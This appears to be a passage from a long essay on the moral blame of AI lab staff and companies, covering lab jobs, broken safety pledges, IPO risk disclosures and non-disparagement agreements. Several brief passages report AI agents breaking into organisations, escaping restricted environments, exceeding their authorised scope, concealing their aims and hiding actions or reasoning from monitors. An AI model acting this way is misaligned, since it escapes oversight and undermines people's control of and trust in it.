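Capabilities researchers contribute directly, and one who finds a way to train models twice as fast may speed up the whole race. Researchers who do the same work can have different purposes. One might welcome a worldwide ban, while another wants to be there when superintelligence arrives. Under the formula, the second is more to blame. A senior person at an AI start-up reportedly told another guest at a party that humanity had about a 50% chance of extinction from AI, and that in the meantime he got to have a nice house and car. If he meant it, he knew the risk, was free to leave, and offered no defence for staying.

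Safety researchers usually know most about the danger and want to reduce it, but they can still contribute to the race. For example, they helped develop the method of training models on human ratings, which made chatbots much easier to sell. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that looking serious about safety also helps a lab recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and win customers. Good research would help the lab do this more than bad research would. A safety researcher can't entirely prevent this, but she can make her name less useful as an advertisement by saying publicly what she thinks of the company's plans.

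Office staff usually contribute least. Suppose an accountant contributes a thousandth as much as a researcher, and is half as responsible for what she contributes because she knows less. If neither of them cares who wins, her blame is one two-thousandth of the researcher's, and it would be absurd to shun her for it. But a recruiter who persuades five brilliant people to leave universities for the lab may well contribute more than most of its engineers.

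### When ignorance is an excuse

Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman separately developed a strong argument that ignorance excuses more than we tend to think. It starts from the idea that somebody who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame only if he is to blame for being ignorant. If he is ignorant because he didn't investigate, we can blame him for that only if he knew he should have investigated, or was to blame for not knowing it. So we have to trace his ignorance back to something he did knowing it was wrong. Such acts may be rare, or at least hard for anyone else to identify.

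Tom, the engineer who has never looked into the risk of extinction, may once have opened an article about it that a colleague sent him, thought he ought to read it, and closed it because he had just taken out a mortgage. In that case, Rosen and Zimmerman can blame him. But if he never imagined that a respectable company would sell something so dangerous, they have to excuse him. That excuse was believable in 2019, but it no longer is, because the heads of the companies have since told the world about the danger.

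Even if Tom is to blame for closing the article, it is unclear how much else he is to blame for. Philosophers discuss a similar case in which Anne sneaks out for a cigarette, misses something she needed to know, and later fails to save an infant's life. Some blame her only for sneaking out, while others also blame her for the death. If the first group is right, Tom's fault is about as serious as choosing not to read something important, however many people his work endangers. Another tradition, which goes back to P. F. Strawson, doesn't require a moment of knowing wrongdoing. On this view, Tom's blame depends on whether he failed to look because he cared too little about other people. An engineer who spends weeks comparing mortgages but no time considering whether his work might kill his neighbours would find it hard to show that he cared enough.

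Rosen and Zimmerman apply the same reasoning to people who know the facts but don't realise that what they are doing is wrong. Guerrero objects, and proposes a principle he calls "Don't Know, Don't Kill". Roughly, if you know that you don't know whether a creature matters morally, you are to blame for killing it unless you think something very important requires it. He uses the principle to argue against killing and eating certain animals. It doesn't apply directly to lab employees, who know that people matter but don't know whether their work will kill anyone. Extending it to every small chance of killing someone would forbid driving. But the underlying thought does apply to an engineer who accepts a 10% risk and has never settled whether taking it is permissible. Her uncertainty gives her a reason to stop and find out. An engineer who believes her work makes extinction less likely has the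 kind of reason Guerrero's exception allows for.

### The argument about "evil"

Many of these questions came up in a 2025 LessWrong exchange under *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares's post urging people to say what they really believe about AI. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought Soares should have gone further. In a comment that begins *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working* in the industry, he argued that critics must be willing to call people evil when they do evil things, including people who do safety work at the labs.

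Thomas, who does capabilities work at Anthropic, called this an unhelpful way to see lab staff. He thought most were somewhere between ordinary people who tell themselves a vague story about doing good and deeply principled people trying hard to improve the world, though a few people in the industry were actively bad. He said that working at a lab takes less of a moral failure than working for a tobacco company, even though it could do far more harm, and that the world would be much safer if evil people were the only ones who could end it.

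Thomas, the Anthropic employee who saw about a 25% chance that his own work was a horrible mistake, did not object to condemning particular acts, such as breaking a commitment or making a cowardly statement to win favour. But he argued that merely having a certain job usually breaks no moral rule, because the people who have it don't believe it does the harm that critics think it does. He made an exception for most roles at OpenAI and Meta. He thought holding one was probably wrong even for somebody who doubts the danger, though only a sign of mediocre ethics.

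The first commenter to reply disputed the inference from "they don't believe it does harm" to "they do no wrong". He argued that if you work hard to elect a politician who turns out to be a crook, or work hard for a company that turns out to be a swindle, you bear some responsibility for cleaning up the mess. He also mentioned laws that make companies liable for harm from their products even when they followed every safety procedure. He concluded that anyone who works for a company that builds a doomsday machine bears some responsibility, whether or not they knew.

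This reply doesn't establish blame, because laws like these can make companies pay even when they did nothing blameworthy. The man who worked for the swindler owes the customers help, but we wouldn't call him a swindler. Nobody can clean up after an extinction, so an employee has to meet whatever obligation he has beforehand, by finding out what he is helping to build. Thomas came close to accepting this. He admitted he had been sloppy and agreed that it is very reasonable to accuse people at the major labs of something like negligence or wilful ignorance, which might be the main moral failing of many of them. He was objecting to people who treat bad outcomes as though the staff had intended them.

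Thomas can't use the defence of ignorance himself, and neither can anyone else who puts the chance of a horrible mistake at 25%. He has to rely on his claim that the work lowers the risk overall.

Another critic accused him of special pleading. The critic wrote that tobacco kills about 8 million people a year and superintelligence could kill about 8 billion. In the critic's view, lab workers think better of themselves than of tobacco workers mainly because the public has spent decades learning to despise the tobacco industry. The critic also argued that people in AI can't plead ignorance, because they are clever, have mostly heard the arguments, and work for chief executives who admit the danger.

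The comparison with tobacco's harms is sound, although it sets actual deaths against possible ones. At a 10% risk of killing everyone, the race has an expected toll of 820 million, or about a century of tobacco deaths, and at 1% the toll is still about a decade's worth. Most people killed by tobacco also chose to smoke, even if addiction made it hard to stop, while almost nobody chose to be part of the race. But superintelligence, unlike cigarettes, might bring enormous benefits.

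The claim about stigma is weaker. A chemist at a cigarette company in 1930 had little reason to think he was helping to kill people, but one who had read the US Surgeon General's report in 1964 had reason to. The evidence had changed along with the industry's reputation, and the new evidence is a good reason to judge the two chemists differently. The parallel would still favour the critic if AI lab employees in 2025 were more like the second chemist, but he had evidence of harm that cigarettes were already doing, whereas they have to rely on disputed forecasts.

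Thomas agreed that a typical lab job has worse expected consequences than a tobacco job, and that someone who took one while sharing all the critic's beliefs would show a worse failure of character than a tobacco worker. But most lab staff don't share those beliefs, and he thought it made no sense to judge their characters by a calculation they would reject. For example, he said, people who promoted communism in the late nineteenth century were not unusually evil. He said that failing to take the arguments seriously reflects badly on a person's character, but that most people would fail in the same way.

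Thomas's critics replied that most people don't in fact do this, because they don't work at AI labs, and that people clever and ambitious enough to gain power have a duty to use it well. A lazy thinker who works at a lab needn't have a worse character than an equally lazy one who sells carpets. But we expect a surgeon to check things that a carpet salesman can ignore, and a surgeon who doesn't check can't use the defence that most people wouldn't have either. So Thomas is right that "evil" is usually the wrong word for the person, but his critics are right that how common the failing is doesn't excuse the conduct.

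Others in the discussion had also distinguished doing evil from being evil. One would tell a researcher that his work was evil, but not that he was. Another brought up Adolf Eichmann, who organised the transport of Jews to the death camps and was apparently a good husband and father. Hannah Arendt presented Eichmann as a thoughtless careerist, but a commenter pointed out that later historians have found he was a committed Nazi who did his job with enthusiasm. He is therefore a poor example of an ordinary man who drifts into evil, and an even worse comparison for a lab engineer, because Eichmann was working towards the deaths of his victims. A researcher who works on alignment at OpenAI, and who lost much of his extended family in the Holocaust, said he found such comparisons abhorrent.

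### Whether to take the job

Many people first face the question of blame when they consider applying to an AI lab. Several software engineers have asked one writer on the Effective Altruism Forum whether they should work at one, and the writer always tells them not to. The writer thinks the labs mainly produce research that brings superhuman machines closer, and that most of their safety work either helps them keep building bigger models or gives them an excuse to.

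Some applicants hope to become whistleblowers. The writer replies that labs will reserve the most important information for senior staff, that a whistleblower usually gets only one chance, and that there may never be a single moment when the danger is obvious to outsiders. Others hope to steer the company, but they would first have to gain influence without being won over, then push against its financial incentives and survive the backlash. People who want to learn to do research don't need to join a lab, because anyone good enough to be hired there as a researcher can already do good research elsewhere. The writer recommends policy work and independent safety organisations instead.

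This argument is persuasive for a junior engineer who expects to change a company's direction, but less so for people with rare skills or offers of senior roles, or for research that needs a lab's models. *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* goes further and casts doubt on whether safety staff can ever catch up, because they are trying to find general methods for containing AI while other engineers keep making the models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world.

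A commenter on that post took nearly the opposite view, arguing that people who work together come to share beliefs, so a lab where some staff keep saying "this will kill us all if we're not really careful" will end up more careful than one where nobody does. For this reason, the commenter thought even capabilities jobs were probably worth taking. Managers may listen more to a worried engineer than to a safety specialist, whom they expect to worry. The argument depends on the engineer changing the company's beliefs faster than the company changes his.

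In the same discussion, in about early 2024, 80,000 Hours disagreed that safety research at labs does net harm, and said that working at a lab could be the best step for some of its readers, even in a role unrelated to safety. It had also advised readers to take "an enormous amount of care" before joining an organisation that might do huge harm. Its critics answered that people could go straight from its job board to an application without seeing this warning. By Lepora and Goodin's test, an adviser who sends a lab many good engineers may be more complicit than any one of them, so it matters a great deal whether applicants read the warning.

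In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, published in November 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained why he was joining Anthropic after almost seven years at the foundation Open Philanthropy, where he mostly studied the risks of AI. He says he will help write the document that sets out how Anthropic's model Claude should behave. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's entire future in double digits, and thinks Anthropic itself could play an important part in this. He also thinks that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk, and that nobody has an adequate plan. He describes the present plan as either getting lucky or having AI systems solve the problem for us.

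He doesn't think the benefits of superintelligence currently justify the danger either. He thinks the only viable defence of building it is that others might do so anyway. He still thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because it can set an example for the industry, share evidence of danger and support regulation. But he is less sure of this than he would like to be, and says his decision doesn't depend on it.

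His reason is that an employee's effect can differ from her employer's. He says that, to a first approximation, anyone who joins an institution strengthens whatever it is already doing, so people who join a harmful one should expect to do harm. But a particular person's work can do enough good to outweigh that harm. He acknowledges that working there might still break a moral rule, and on that question he relies largely on his intuition that some people he knows at such institutions are acting rightly. The example of the aid workers in the Rwandan camps makes this intuition plausible, but his intuition is weaker evidence because he was about to become a colleague of the people he was judging.

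One commenter thought the essay read like a full justification for turning the job down, and that Carlsmith could do more good campaigning for an international treaty. Another replied that Carlsmith weighed the objections differently. Carlsmith says that much of his doubt is about whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere, but he chooses not to go into detail. Readers can therefore judge his argument that such a job is permissible much better than his claim that it may be the best one for him.

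*Mikhail Samin's Shortform* says that dozens of people do capabilities work at Anthropic because they think it is good for the world to have the company at the frontier. Samin tells them to check whether the company's actions make sense given the goals they think it has. Thomas thinks it extremely implausible that Anthropic's leaders are conspiring to deceive the staff. He worries more that well-meaning leaders have biased beliefs, and about whether the company's failures are bad enough to make his own contribution harmful. Those are the right things to ask, but an employee has to keep asking them. In a separate discussion of his job, somebody recommended always having at least two alternative plans that one really believes in. Thomas answered that he had thought a fair amount about the alternatives when he accepted the offer, but arguably much too little since.

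### The scientists who stayed at Los Alamos

The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Late in 1944 he learned that the Germans had given up, and he was the only physicist who then left the project. The head of security at Los Alamos threatened him and falsely accused him of meeting Soviet agents.

Rotblat later described why others had stayed. Most often they were curious whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others agreed with him but feared for their careers. Robert Wilson, who had joined after thinking hard about what German physicists could do, half-heartedly considered leaving when Germany surrendered. He remained until the bombs fell on Japan, and later regretted staying.

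The case shows how easily people can keep working after their reason for starting has gone. A lab employee who says that a careless rival would otherwise get there first has a defence only while that is true. She would do well to decide in advance what would make her leave, such as a treaty, or evidence that her company is a year ahead. Carlsmith thinks there may come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and one of his readers asked what conditions would make that a good idea.

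It is less clear what good Rotblat did by leaving. He didn't expect to affect the project, and the bomb was finished without him. He had also agreed to hide his motive, and told colleagues that he was worried about his wife in Poland, so his example couldn't persuade any of them. Much later his decision led to the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists discussed arms control, and to a Nobel Peace Prize. But we remember him because of that success, and there may be forgotten people who resigned from other projects and achieved nothing. Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, who also worked on the bomb, seem to have been following their consciences too when they gave its secrets to Stalin.

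The comparison between Rotblat's project and the AI labs fails in some important ways. Rotblat's colleagues were racing against one enemy, whose bomb programme turned out to amount to very little. The labs have several rivals whose products anyone can try, so their reason for racing may weaken but is unlikely to disappear suddenly. The physicists were also making a weapon for a government that meant to use it, while no lab intends to kill anybody. But a lab employee who resigns can tell the newspapers why, which Rotblat couldn't do.

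A critic of 80,000 Hours suggested a closer parallel. Suppose the physicist Hans Bethe had just calculated a 10% chance that the first atomic bomb test would set fire to the atmosphere. Should you take a job on the Manhattan Project, unless the job was to shut it down? The real physicists considered this danger and concluded that it was practically impossible. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly said he would have stopped if the chance had been more than about three in a million. A researcher who puts the risk from superintelligence at 10% accepts a risk about 33,000 times Compton's limit.

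80,000 Hours replied that working at an AI lab differs from building nuclear weapons, which was harmful, because a leading and careful AI project could greatly reduce the danger to humanity. This argument can help an employee justify her work only if her company is careful, which she has to judge by how it behaves when caution puts it at a disadvantage.

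## What the companies promised, said and did

Someone can accept that a company is morally permitted to build superintelligence and still object to how the company does it. A surgeon who is right to operate still does wrong by lying about the odds, or by carrying on after promising to stop if the bleeding got worse. Critics accuse the AI companies of breaking their commitments, playing down the danger and continuing despite clear warnings.

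Judging companies only by the number of promises they broke would be unfair, because a company that makes no promises can't break any. Anthropic faces many of these accusations partly because it presented itself as the careful company and wrote detailed rules for itself.

### A rule relaxed just before it applied

Anthropic's main commitments are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023. The policy requires stronger protections for models with more dangerous abilities. At a level called ASL-3, Anthropic had to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model.

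In May 2025, about a week before announcing its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic changed its security rules so that it no longer had to be able to stop theft by an employee with any access to "systems that process model weights". Greenblatt accused the company of quietly weakening its requirements at the last minute so that it could meet them. Anthropic called the change minor and described the employees the rules no longer covered as "sophisticated insiders".

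Whether it was minor depends on how many employees had that access, which outsiders didn't know. The exemption would be narrow if 20 people out of 1,000 had it, but if 600 did, the rule would no longer cover most of the staff. Greenblatt guessed that the phrase included anyone who could work with the weights without going through a tightly restricted interface.

He also thought the weaker rule was defensible for models that might help somebody make a biological or chemical weapon, since strict security is hard and slows research. He found it too weak for models that could automate AI research. The new rule may have been partly reasonable, but the timing was bad. If a company can relax a requirement days before having to meet it, the requirement gives outsiders very little assurance.

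Anthropic keeps a public page that lists changes to the policy. One commenter had assumed that such policies were just public relations, but he counted the page as slight evidence against that view, because a company planning to cheat would have no reason to keep one.

### The pledge to pause

In the policy, Anthropic also pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The company dropped this pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

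Some critics say Anthropic lied to the public by presenting the policy as binding. The company gives the same defence it gives for racing at all, that if a careful lab stops alone, less careful ones catch up. The policy had also allowed Anthropic to loosen it. In the 2025 discussion, Greenblatt guessed that if Anthropic couldn't meet its own standards, its leaders would still do whatever they thought best. One way, which he said the rules allowed, was to loosen the policy substantially and explain that other companies were taking worse precautions. He did not expect them to break the rules outright.

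So the charge of lying is hard to prove, but there is a good case that the pledge misled people. A promise to pause is useful mainly when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage, and the disadvantage is greatest when rivals are close. If any lead in this race is only a few months, as Bostrom thinks, a company that will pause only when it is well ahead may never have to pause. Anthropic withdrew the pledge in public before it had to act on it. That is better than breaking it secretly, but it doesn't help an engineer who joined because of the pledge and spent three years making the models more capable.

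### What Amodei told his investors

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who invested early in Anthropic, came away from talking to Amodei believing that the company had committed not to push the frontier of AI capabilities. Gwern Branwen, an essayist who writes about AI, said he got a similar impression from a conversation with Amodei in October 2022. He understood that Anthropic would build the strongest models for its research but release only second-best ones, to avoid pushing its competitors to go faster. Another early investor reportedly thought the same.

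The first two versions of Claude fitted this account. But in March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which the company said advanced the frontier, and its later releases have routinely done so too.

Anthropic employees have answered that there was never an explicit commitment, and that people mistook the company's strategy at the time for a commitment. Anthropic had been more careful in print, writing that it must "make every effort" to keep safety research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, but also that too much caution would leave careful researchers far behind the frontier.

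Several people separately reported the same impression, so Amodei probably said something that encouraged it. But a LessWrong commenter listed at least six explanations. The investors may have read too much into his words, or he may have put things badly or changed his mind later. He may also have been deliberately vague to reassure investors, lied to them, or deceived himself. Outsiders can establish what Anthropic released and when, and what the investors say they believed. They would need notes of the conversations or the company's internal plans to choose between the explanations.

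We can judge some of Amodei's conduct without knowing his motive. If he knew that investors had put in money because of a misunderstanding, he ought to have corrected it clearly when the company's plans changed, even if the misunderstanding was innocent. The commenter also concluded that people should be more sceptical of Amodei's other reassurances.

### Promises at the other companies

In 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on controlling superintelligence and promised it, over four years, a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Fortune reported in 2024 that the team never received anything close to that. OpenAI dissolved the team after less than a year and said it was spreading the work across its other research groups. That may be a sensible way to organise research, but it gave outsiders no way to check whether the promised computing power had gone to safety.

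At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google and other leading AI companies promised to be open about how they tested their most powerful models. Google made DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro available to users in March 2025 but didn't publish its safety report until some weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them and that outside testers had examined the model.

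At the same summit, xAI had promised to publish a safety framework. It released a draft in February 2025 and gave itself three months to finish. TechCrunch reported that xAI missed the deadline without acknowledging it. xAI released the final version in August.

Meta's change of position is harder to condemn. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg argued for giving away the weights of Meta's models, and a year later he wrote that the company would have to be careful about which ones it released. He could fairly answer that he had always allowed for this, since he also said in 2024 that Meta wouldn't release a model if doing so seemed irresponsible. People who fear that anyone can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model should be glad that he didn't treat his earlier position as a promise.

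### What leaders tell different audiences

A company that sells shares to the American public must describe the risks to its business in a document that its officers and directors sign. Before Anthropic filed such a document, The State of AI observed that the company had so far been able to discuss the risk of extinction with unusually few consequences for itself.

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, 93 of its 335 pages are about risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people inside the company share the concern. Anthropic also says that its models have become better at getting around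 some safety techniques, including by concealing their aims, so it may become less able to measure whether they are aligned. It adds that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophe.

Anthropic describes these dangers to investors more gently than its own staff do. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) quotes a passage in which the company tells investors that AI is dangerous "if not developed and deployed responsibly". An investor could take that to mean that only careless companies are dangerous. But Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, had said a month earlier that the company had no plan for aligning superintelligence.

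In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, complains that the company mentions extinction only briefly and plays down the danger "quite a lot" to sound like a normal business. Anthropic declined to answer the Los Angeles Times' questions, citing the rules on what a company may say while it is selling shares. It could fairly point out that nobody knows how to calculate the risk, and that a made-up number doesn't belong in a legal document. That excuses leaving out a percentage, but the company could still have written that it doesn't yet know how to control the systems it hopes to build.

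The long list of dangers is also weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe. Companies have a legal reason to list everything that might go wrong, because investors find it harder to sue over a risk they were told about. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, who says long lists are common.

Critics and defenders of Amodei also judge him by different standards. He is unusually frank compared with most chief executives, who never warn that their product might cause a disaster. One critic replied earlier in 2026 that this is the wrong comparison for somebody whose product could kill everyone. He pointed out that Amodei gave his 25% figure only when an interviewer asked, and that few people outside the field would know what things going "really, really badly" meant. The critic has a point, because we expect a drug company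 to print a deadly side effect on the packet, not just admit it when asked. But Amodei has since published two long essays calling for a slower pace, so the complaint was fairer before September than it is now.

Amodei's public statements about AI risk have changed over time. In 2023 he told the US Senate about "the abstract and distant nature of long-term risks", and suggested that lawmakers practise on nearer ones. In July 2025 he said he saw "absolutely no evidence" that people would be unable to control the technology. In September 2026 he warned that within six to twelve months an AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that took over the internet. AI improved a great deal in those three years, so he may have changed his mind. But in March 2023 Anthropic had said it should always act as if alignment might prove extremely hard until it had good evidence otherwise. Seeing no evidence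 of a problem, as Amodei said in 2025, is a much lower standard than that.

The labs have also lobbied against rules of the kind they now request. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill to make developers of the largest models write and follow safety plans. Altman had asked the Senate a year earlier for an agency to license powerful AI, but OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that Congress should set the rules. Google and Meta also opposed it, while Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for amendments, including one to stop the state from enforcing the rules before any harm had happened. After legislators made many of the changes it wanted, Anthropic told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he vetoed it.

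Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so making companies pay for disasters was better than dictating their methods. That is reasonable for most accidents, but not for extinction, because nobody would be left to pay. Amodei seems to have changed his position considerably since then, as he now wants the government to be able to block training before any harm occurs.

Companies can also mislead people by staying silent. A company that penalises a model for what it writes in its reasoning may teach the model to hide that reasoning. In 2025 Greenblatt noticed that OpenAI claimed not to train its models this way, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI didn't say whether they did. He suspected that Anthropic did. He argued that critics should make companies uncomfortable about withholding such information. Anthropic soon addressed the question in the report on its next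 model, and he thanked the company.

### After the break-ins

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured security tests, according to the news agency Anadolu. Neither company intended these incidents, so the fairest way to judge their restraint is by how they responded.

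OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September. The UK's AI Security Institute had found Astra's reasoning much harder to monitor than that of earlier models, according to Greenblatt. Later that month a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models.

According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. It told the public on 23 October. It has also informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

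The pause lasted less than two weeks, which could be enough if it fixed the problem. It is more worrying that OpenAI decided for itself when the problem was fixed, since we don't usually let an airline certify its own repairs. Redwood Research and another nonprofit, METR, had reviewed OpenAI's systems earlier in the year and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers said in October that they hadn't verified this.

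OpenAI also gave up a valuable release. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, which didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is good evidence of restraint, because a company that cared only about sales would have released the model. But by late November OpenAI had released a successor, Astra 6.2. Outsiders would need to test both models to judge whether the company had fixed the fault or merely waited.

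### Calling for a slowdown while speeding up

In July, lab employees published an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei reused the phrase in his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of the essay. At the end of the month, they signed a voluntary agreement at the White House to police themselves.

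On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, and Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) notes that there had been no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks since the first essay. Meanwhile the companies kept releasing models. OpenAI released Astra 6.2 within about a week of proposing a way to measure the pace of progress, according to Mowshowitz in thezvi's *AI #196*.

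A company can want a rule for everyone and decline to follow it alone without contradicting itself, so this is not necessarily hypocrisy. Suppose a lab scores the possible outcomes as follows, with higher numbers better for the lab.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab slows down | 3 | 0 |
| Lab races | 4 | 1 |

The lab gets one point more by racing, whatever the rival does. If the rival reasons the same way, both race and get 1 point each, though each would have got 3 if both had slowed down. A law that penalized racing by more than one point would make slowing down the better choice for each lab. So a lab in this position should race while sincerely asking for the law.

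The argument depends on the 0 in the top right corner, which is the payoff for slowing down alone. If a lab's leaders believe that the race might kill them, they may not think that slowing down alone is so much worse than racing. It might reduce the danger if their own models are among the most dangerous, or if rivals copy their methods. If slowing down alone is worth 2, the lab should do it even when the rival races, because racing too is worth only 1. A chief executive who says that he has no choice is claiming that the payoff for slowing down alone is very low, and he should explain why.

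Even a lab that is right to race can be a hypocrite if it asks for a rule and then works to weaken it, or if it goes faster than the competition requires. Amodei's latest proposals do well on the first test, since they would restrict Anthropic. He wants Congress to require independent audits, let regulators block dangerous models, and make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. It would be fair to call him a hypocrite if Anthropic's lobbyists later tried to remove those provisions from a bill, as critics say they did in California.

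David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, has a more cynical explanation. He calls the plan "regulatory capture", because big labs can absorb the fixed costs of complying and small firms can't. That may be true, but safety advocates answer that small models can be dangerous too, especially when anyone can download and alter them. One way to test his theory is to offer the labs a law that exempts small developers, since a company that wanted only to hurt its smaller competitors would oppose the exemption.

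On 5 November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that one group had found Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as fast as the year before. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic tells investors that its business will lose to rivals unless it can use AI to improve AI, and that it will admit outside evaluators but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

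Amodei has since gone a little further. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety, security and related teams, and is moving more than 100 other employees. Amodei says no incident caused the delay, and admits that continuing smaller experiments will make up some of the lost time.

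Six weeks is a real sacrifice in a race where leads last a few months, but it is small next to the reported acceleration. If Anthropic works twice as fast as last year and stops for six weeks, it still does as much in the remaining 46 weeks as it would have done in 92 weeks at last year's pace. Anthropic could reply that the whole industry has sped up and it is only keeping pace. Checking this would require the same measurement for its rivals.

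Anthropic would also struggle to argue that it can't afford to wait. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, and raised another $81.3 billion by selling shares in November. Its other shareholders can't force it to hurry either, because the founders will together control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). As a public benefit corporation, it must also balance investors' profits against the interests of the people its conduct affects.

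A long pause would still hurt Anthropic. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of the company's revenue last quarter came from models less than six months old, and that it has committed to pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers whether or not business is good. But Anthropic chose to sign those contracts while it was warning the world about the race, so it can't use the payments as an excuse for staying in it.

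The second essay appeared eleven days after the shares began trading. The timing is consistent with the cynical view that Amodei waited until he had the investors' money, and with the defense that the rules kept him quiet during the sale. A defender can also argue that a man who cared only about the share price wouldn't have announced a delay at all.

Shortly before the essay appeared, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their companies could no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Amodei confirmed part of this. He has also said that Anthropic will extend its delay if he isn't satisfied with its security progress by January, but so far only the company can say whether that condition has been met.

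## What pay, contracts, friendship and hostility do to what people say

Outsiders can't inspect a lab, so they rely heavily on what its current and former employees tell them. When Coxon resigned, he claimed that this testimony is skewed. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press, but that he hears the same people express fear privately. Some defenders of the labs say they hold back too, because their critics make speaking so unpleasant.

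### Shares that haven't vested

AI labs pay researchers partly in shares that vest, or become theirs to keep, only after they have worked there for some time. A researcher who quits before then to criticise the company loses those shares. If she waits until they vest, she owns part of a company whose value might fall if people believed her. One employee's complaints will rarely lower the value of a huge company, so the fear of losing unvested shares is usually a much stronger pressure to stay quiet than the fear of making vested ones worth less.

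Coxon's is the best-documented case. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he gave up his Anthropic equity to leave. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he had worked there for four months and needed six for any of it to vest. People who lose something by speaking are more believable, though Coxon lost less than the headlines suggested. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* adds that he still holds shares in OpenAI. He accused both companies and said that OpenAI's staff took the danger less seriously, which makes it less likely that he was trying to hurt Anthropic to help OpenAI.

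Other researchers who quit over safety had typically stayed for years, until their shares vested. Perhaps the money delayed them, or perhaps it takes years to lose faith in an employer. We can't tell which from Coxon's case, because the pressure didn't stop him, and the people it does stop don't give interviews about it.

### Promises not to criticise

A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticize someone, usually a former employer. In 2024 the public learned that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign one, and that those who refused risked losing their vested shares. Current employees might not have known about the agreement, because it came with the paperwork for leaving.

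OpenAI answered that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, wouldn't do so whatever people had or hadn't signed, and had changed its documents. Altman said that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". Senators then asked the company to remove any other terms it could use to punish critics, such as the power to bar them from the private events where staff can sell their shares. OpenAI repeated its answer about cancelling equity. One critic thought the company would probably never exclude anyone, because that would look terrible, but that the ambiguity still left former employees a little afraid.

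OpenAI never carried out the threat, but that is also only weak evidence that the threat had no effect. If everyone who was tempted to speak signed the agreement and kept quiet, the company would never have had to cancel anything.

That summer Habryka, in *Habryka's Shortform Feed*, accused Anthropic of something similar. He said it had offered at least one employee a significant sum to promise never to criticise the company or tell anyone about the promise. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that the company had never tied such agreements to vested equity. He said it had put standard non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States, but had later recognised that this conflicted with its mission and had been removing them since June. He added that people who had signed were free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce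 the agreements against anyone who raised safety concerns.

McCandlish also regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention the agreements themselves. Habryka said that, as far as he could tell, this was a lie, because the agreements he had seen were perfectly clear that people could not. A former employee confirmed that his own agreement clearly barred him from mentioning it, but thought McCandlish might not have known about it. Anthropic then said it wasn't claiming that it had never offered a confidential agreement, and it released the former employee from his.

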